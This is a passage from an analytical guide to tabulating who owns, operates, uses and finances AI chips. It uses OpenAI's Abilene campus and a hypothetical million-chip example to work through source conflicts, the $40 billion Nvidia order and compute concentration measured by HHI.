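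There is no public record of a loan for the chips themselves. Oracle raises much of its money at the company level, including $10 billion from shares and $10 billion from debt in November 2026. Oracle also says some of its funding comes from suppliers. ServerNews doesn't name them, so a chip or server supplier could be one of the lenders.

Abilene's ownership entry shouldn't be copied to Oracle's other sites. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* lists customer-supplied hardware among the ways Oracle is financing its expansion. Where customers supply the hardware, they may own the chips and Oracle may only run them.

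### Other chips near Abilene

In March 2026 Microsoft took over a planned expansion next to OpenAI's eight-building campus, with two more buildings and a new power plant. Microsoft's buildings need separate rows from OpenAI's. All ten buildings together are expected to supply 2.1 gigawatts, compared with 1.2 gigawatts for the original eight, so attributing the full amount to OpenAI would overstate its power there by 75%.

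The row for Microsoft's buildings has changed quickly. Early that March, The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reported that Meta was considering the space and that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to help keep AMD's chips out of it. Microsoft had the project by the end of the month. The deposit belongs in a note on this row, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia guaranteed anything for the original campus.

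A developer called Vantage is building a second Oracle site for OpenAI about 20 kilometres away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* also gives its location as Abilene and projects 3.6 million H100e, none of which was running in July 2026. Entering Shackelford's projected figure for the original campus would overstate that campus's capacity by a factor of at least three and a half.

### Choosing between conflicting sources

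Many conflicts between sources disappear once the analyst checks what each one is describing. The Decoder wrote in 2025 that Crusoe would operate the Abilene facility. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) says that Oracle operates the buildings as part of its cloud. These can both be right, because Crusoe can run the power and cooling while Oracle runs the servers, but only Oracle belongs in the operator column for the chips. The distinction also matters when a facility fails. The Business Times reported that winter weather damaged some cooling machinery and put buildings offline for days, leaving Oracle with chips it couldn't run.

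If the sources really disagree, a signed contract or regulatory filing is usually the best evidence of who owns or guarantees something. A public statement by the company in that role is the next best, followed by press reports based on unnamed sources and then outside estimates. Outside estimates can be better than a company's statement on physical questions, such as whether a building is finished, because a satellite image doesn't depend on what the company wants investors to believe.

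Newer evidence is better for anything that changes, even when it describes the past. In April 2026 Epoch AI wrote that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, around half of what Oracle had probably bought from Nvidia that year by then. Its newer timeline has only 127,000 H100e running in late September, because Building 2 wasn't ready until December. That would be about a quarter of Oracle's purchases, although some chips for Building 2 may already have arrived.

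The number of articles reporting a figure is a poor guide to how well supported it is. Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips* and SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) both repeat a single Financial Times report, so they count as one source. When two independent sources still conflict after these checks, the table should give a range that includes both figures.

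### The $40 billion report

According to the Financial Times report, Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. That works out at $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the usual price of GB200 racks at less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking:

*400,000 GPUs × less than $50,000 = less than $20 billion*

One possible explanation is that the report's figure counts GB200 modules, which have two GPUs each. That would make 800,000 GPUs, which would cost exactly $40 billion at $50,000 each.

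The site's eight buildings have 824 MW, too little power for 800,000 GPUs. At about 2,080 watts per B200, including other IT equipment, that many would need nearly 1.7 gigawatts. With 400,000 GPUs, the site would have 2,060 watts for each, which is very close to the B200 figure. The Decoder also reported that each building could hold up to 50,000 Blackwell chips, or 400,000 in total. The count of 400,000 is therefore probably right if it means single GPUs.

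The $40 billion must then cover something else. Epoch AI suggests that it could include equipment other than computers, or a larger project than the first 400,000 GPUs. Siegler quotes a construction cost of $1.4 billion per building, or $11.2 billion for all eight. With $20 billion of computing equipment, the total is $31.2 billion, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's capital cost. That leaves almost $9 billion unexplained, so a larger project seems more likely. Oracle and OpenAI were discussing an expansion from mid-2025, but they dropped it in March 2026.

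The table should therefore use 400,000 GPUs as the planned number and leave the $40 billion out of any price calculation. Confusing GPUs with racks can cause a much larger error. RCR Wireless wrote that the site would support up to 400,000 "GB200 NVL72 units", but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs. Taken literally, that would be 28.8 million GPUs, with more than three times the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

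### Which column answers which question

| Question | Columns | Million-chip world | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could train a large model next month? | User and date | L, and perhaps A | OpenAI |
| Who could a government order to stop? | Operator, user and country | A, N, L and whoever runs the vehicle's chips | Oracle and OpenAI, and Crusoe for the power |
| Who loses money if the user stops paying? | Owner, lender and guarantor | A and the vehicle first | Oracle first |

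The user column gives only an upper limit on how many chips a company could use in one training run. L's 650,000 chips belong to three owners and may be in many data centres, and L probably needs some of them to serve its customers. The date also matters, because chips that arrive in six months can't be used in a training run next month.

A government that wants to stop a training run can order the laboratory, or whoever can switch off its machines, to do so. In the million-chip world, an order to A alone would cover the 300,000 of L's chips that A runs. A could also withhold from L the 150,000 it rents from N, but L would keep the vehicle's 200,000. The table doesn't list an operator for the vehicle's chips, so the analyst would have to find out who runs them before advising a government. At Abilene, the site and the main companies are all American, so the United States has authority over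 every part of it.

To work out who would bear a loss, the analyst has to follow the contracts in order. If L stops paying, A loses rent on 450,000 chips but still owes N for 150,000 of them. N loses nothing unless A also stops paying. If OpenAI stopped paying for Abilene, Oracle would lose the income while still owing 15 years of rent on the buildings. JPMorgan would be at risk only if Oracle then stopped paying that rent and the site's owners couldn't repay their loan. An undisclosed guarantee could move some of these losses to another company, so that column is marked "unknown" rather than "none".

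### Concentration by owner and by user

In the million-chip example, company A owns 50% of the compute but uses only 20%, while company L owns none and uses 65%. The claim that "the largest company has 65% of compute" is therefore true only if compute is counted by use.

Concentration by owner is the right figure for questions about who can set rental prices, refuse customers or choose which supplier's chips to buy. It is also more informative about the distant future, because the chips go back to their owners when the leases end. Concentration by user is better for forecasting which laboratories can train the most capable models while the current contracts last. A merger between two laboratories that rent all their compute would not change concentration by owner.

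The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a common summary measure, is the sum of every company's squared share. It is 1 if one company has everything and close to zero if thousands of companies have equal shares. The figures below treat the "others" as many tiny companies.

| Measure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| By owner, with the vehicle independent | A, 50% | 0.33 |
| By owner, if A controls the vehicle | A, 70% | 0.53 |
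| By user | L, 65% | 0.47 |

Compute use is more concentrated than ownership if the vehicle is independent, but less concentrated if A controls it. One uncertain entry in the parent column can therefore reverse the comparison, so anyone who publishes a figure should explain how they treated such vehicles.

The figure also needs a note on which chips its total includes. At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of all AI compute, while five developers used about 38% of the compute that was running. These percentages are shares of different totals, and Google and Meta are included in both percentages.

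### Comparing the table with a supplier network

In their 2026 map of the AI industry, Cen and colleagues recorded links between organisations instead of batches of chips. They searched Google for news about 36 AI model providers, month by month from November 2022 onwards. A language model then read each document twice to find the links.

The paper also measured concentration using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Among 740 companies linked by computing and hardware deals, the HHI was 0.054, higher than in the other parts of the industry the paper compared. A market of about 18 equal-sized companies would have the same HHI. But this figure is based on the number of relationships, not on chips or money, and according to the paper, weighting by revenue would probably give a higher one.

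In the million-chip world, the rentals form four links: A to L, N to A, N to the chip supplier, and the vehicle to L. N and L each appear in two links, although L uses 65% of the chips and N uses none. The link for 50,000 chips also counts as much as the one for 450,000.

The network shows dependencies that the table leaves out. TSMC neither owns nor uses the chips, so it does not appear in the table's columns for holders. In the network, it ranks furthest upstream among the suppliers because so many other companies depend on what it makes.

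Most of the stated gaps are in coverage. The researchers used public pages, mainly in English, and left out commercial databases such as PitchBook. Their software couldn't read pages that were paywalled or that blocked it. The map is most complete around the 36 model providers they searched for by name. Oracle, CoreWeave and Crusoe aren't on that list, so a loan to Crusoe is likely to appear only if an article about one of the 36 mentions it.

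About 80% of the links in a given month are supported by only one document. Even when there are more, they may disagree. In February 2026, 31 documents described Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, but some gave the amount as up to $100 billion and others as roughly $20 billion.

The network is most useful for finding rows missing from the table and, because it records acquisitions, for matching subsidiaries to parents. Before adding a row, the analyst should open the source document and look for a chip count, a power figure or a price. The analyst should also check the document's date, because the network labels each link as proposed, established or ended based on what was true when the document came out. An article from early March 2026 could link Meta to the Abilene expansion, which went to Microsoft three weeks later.
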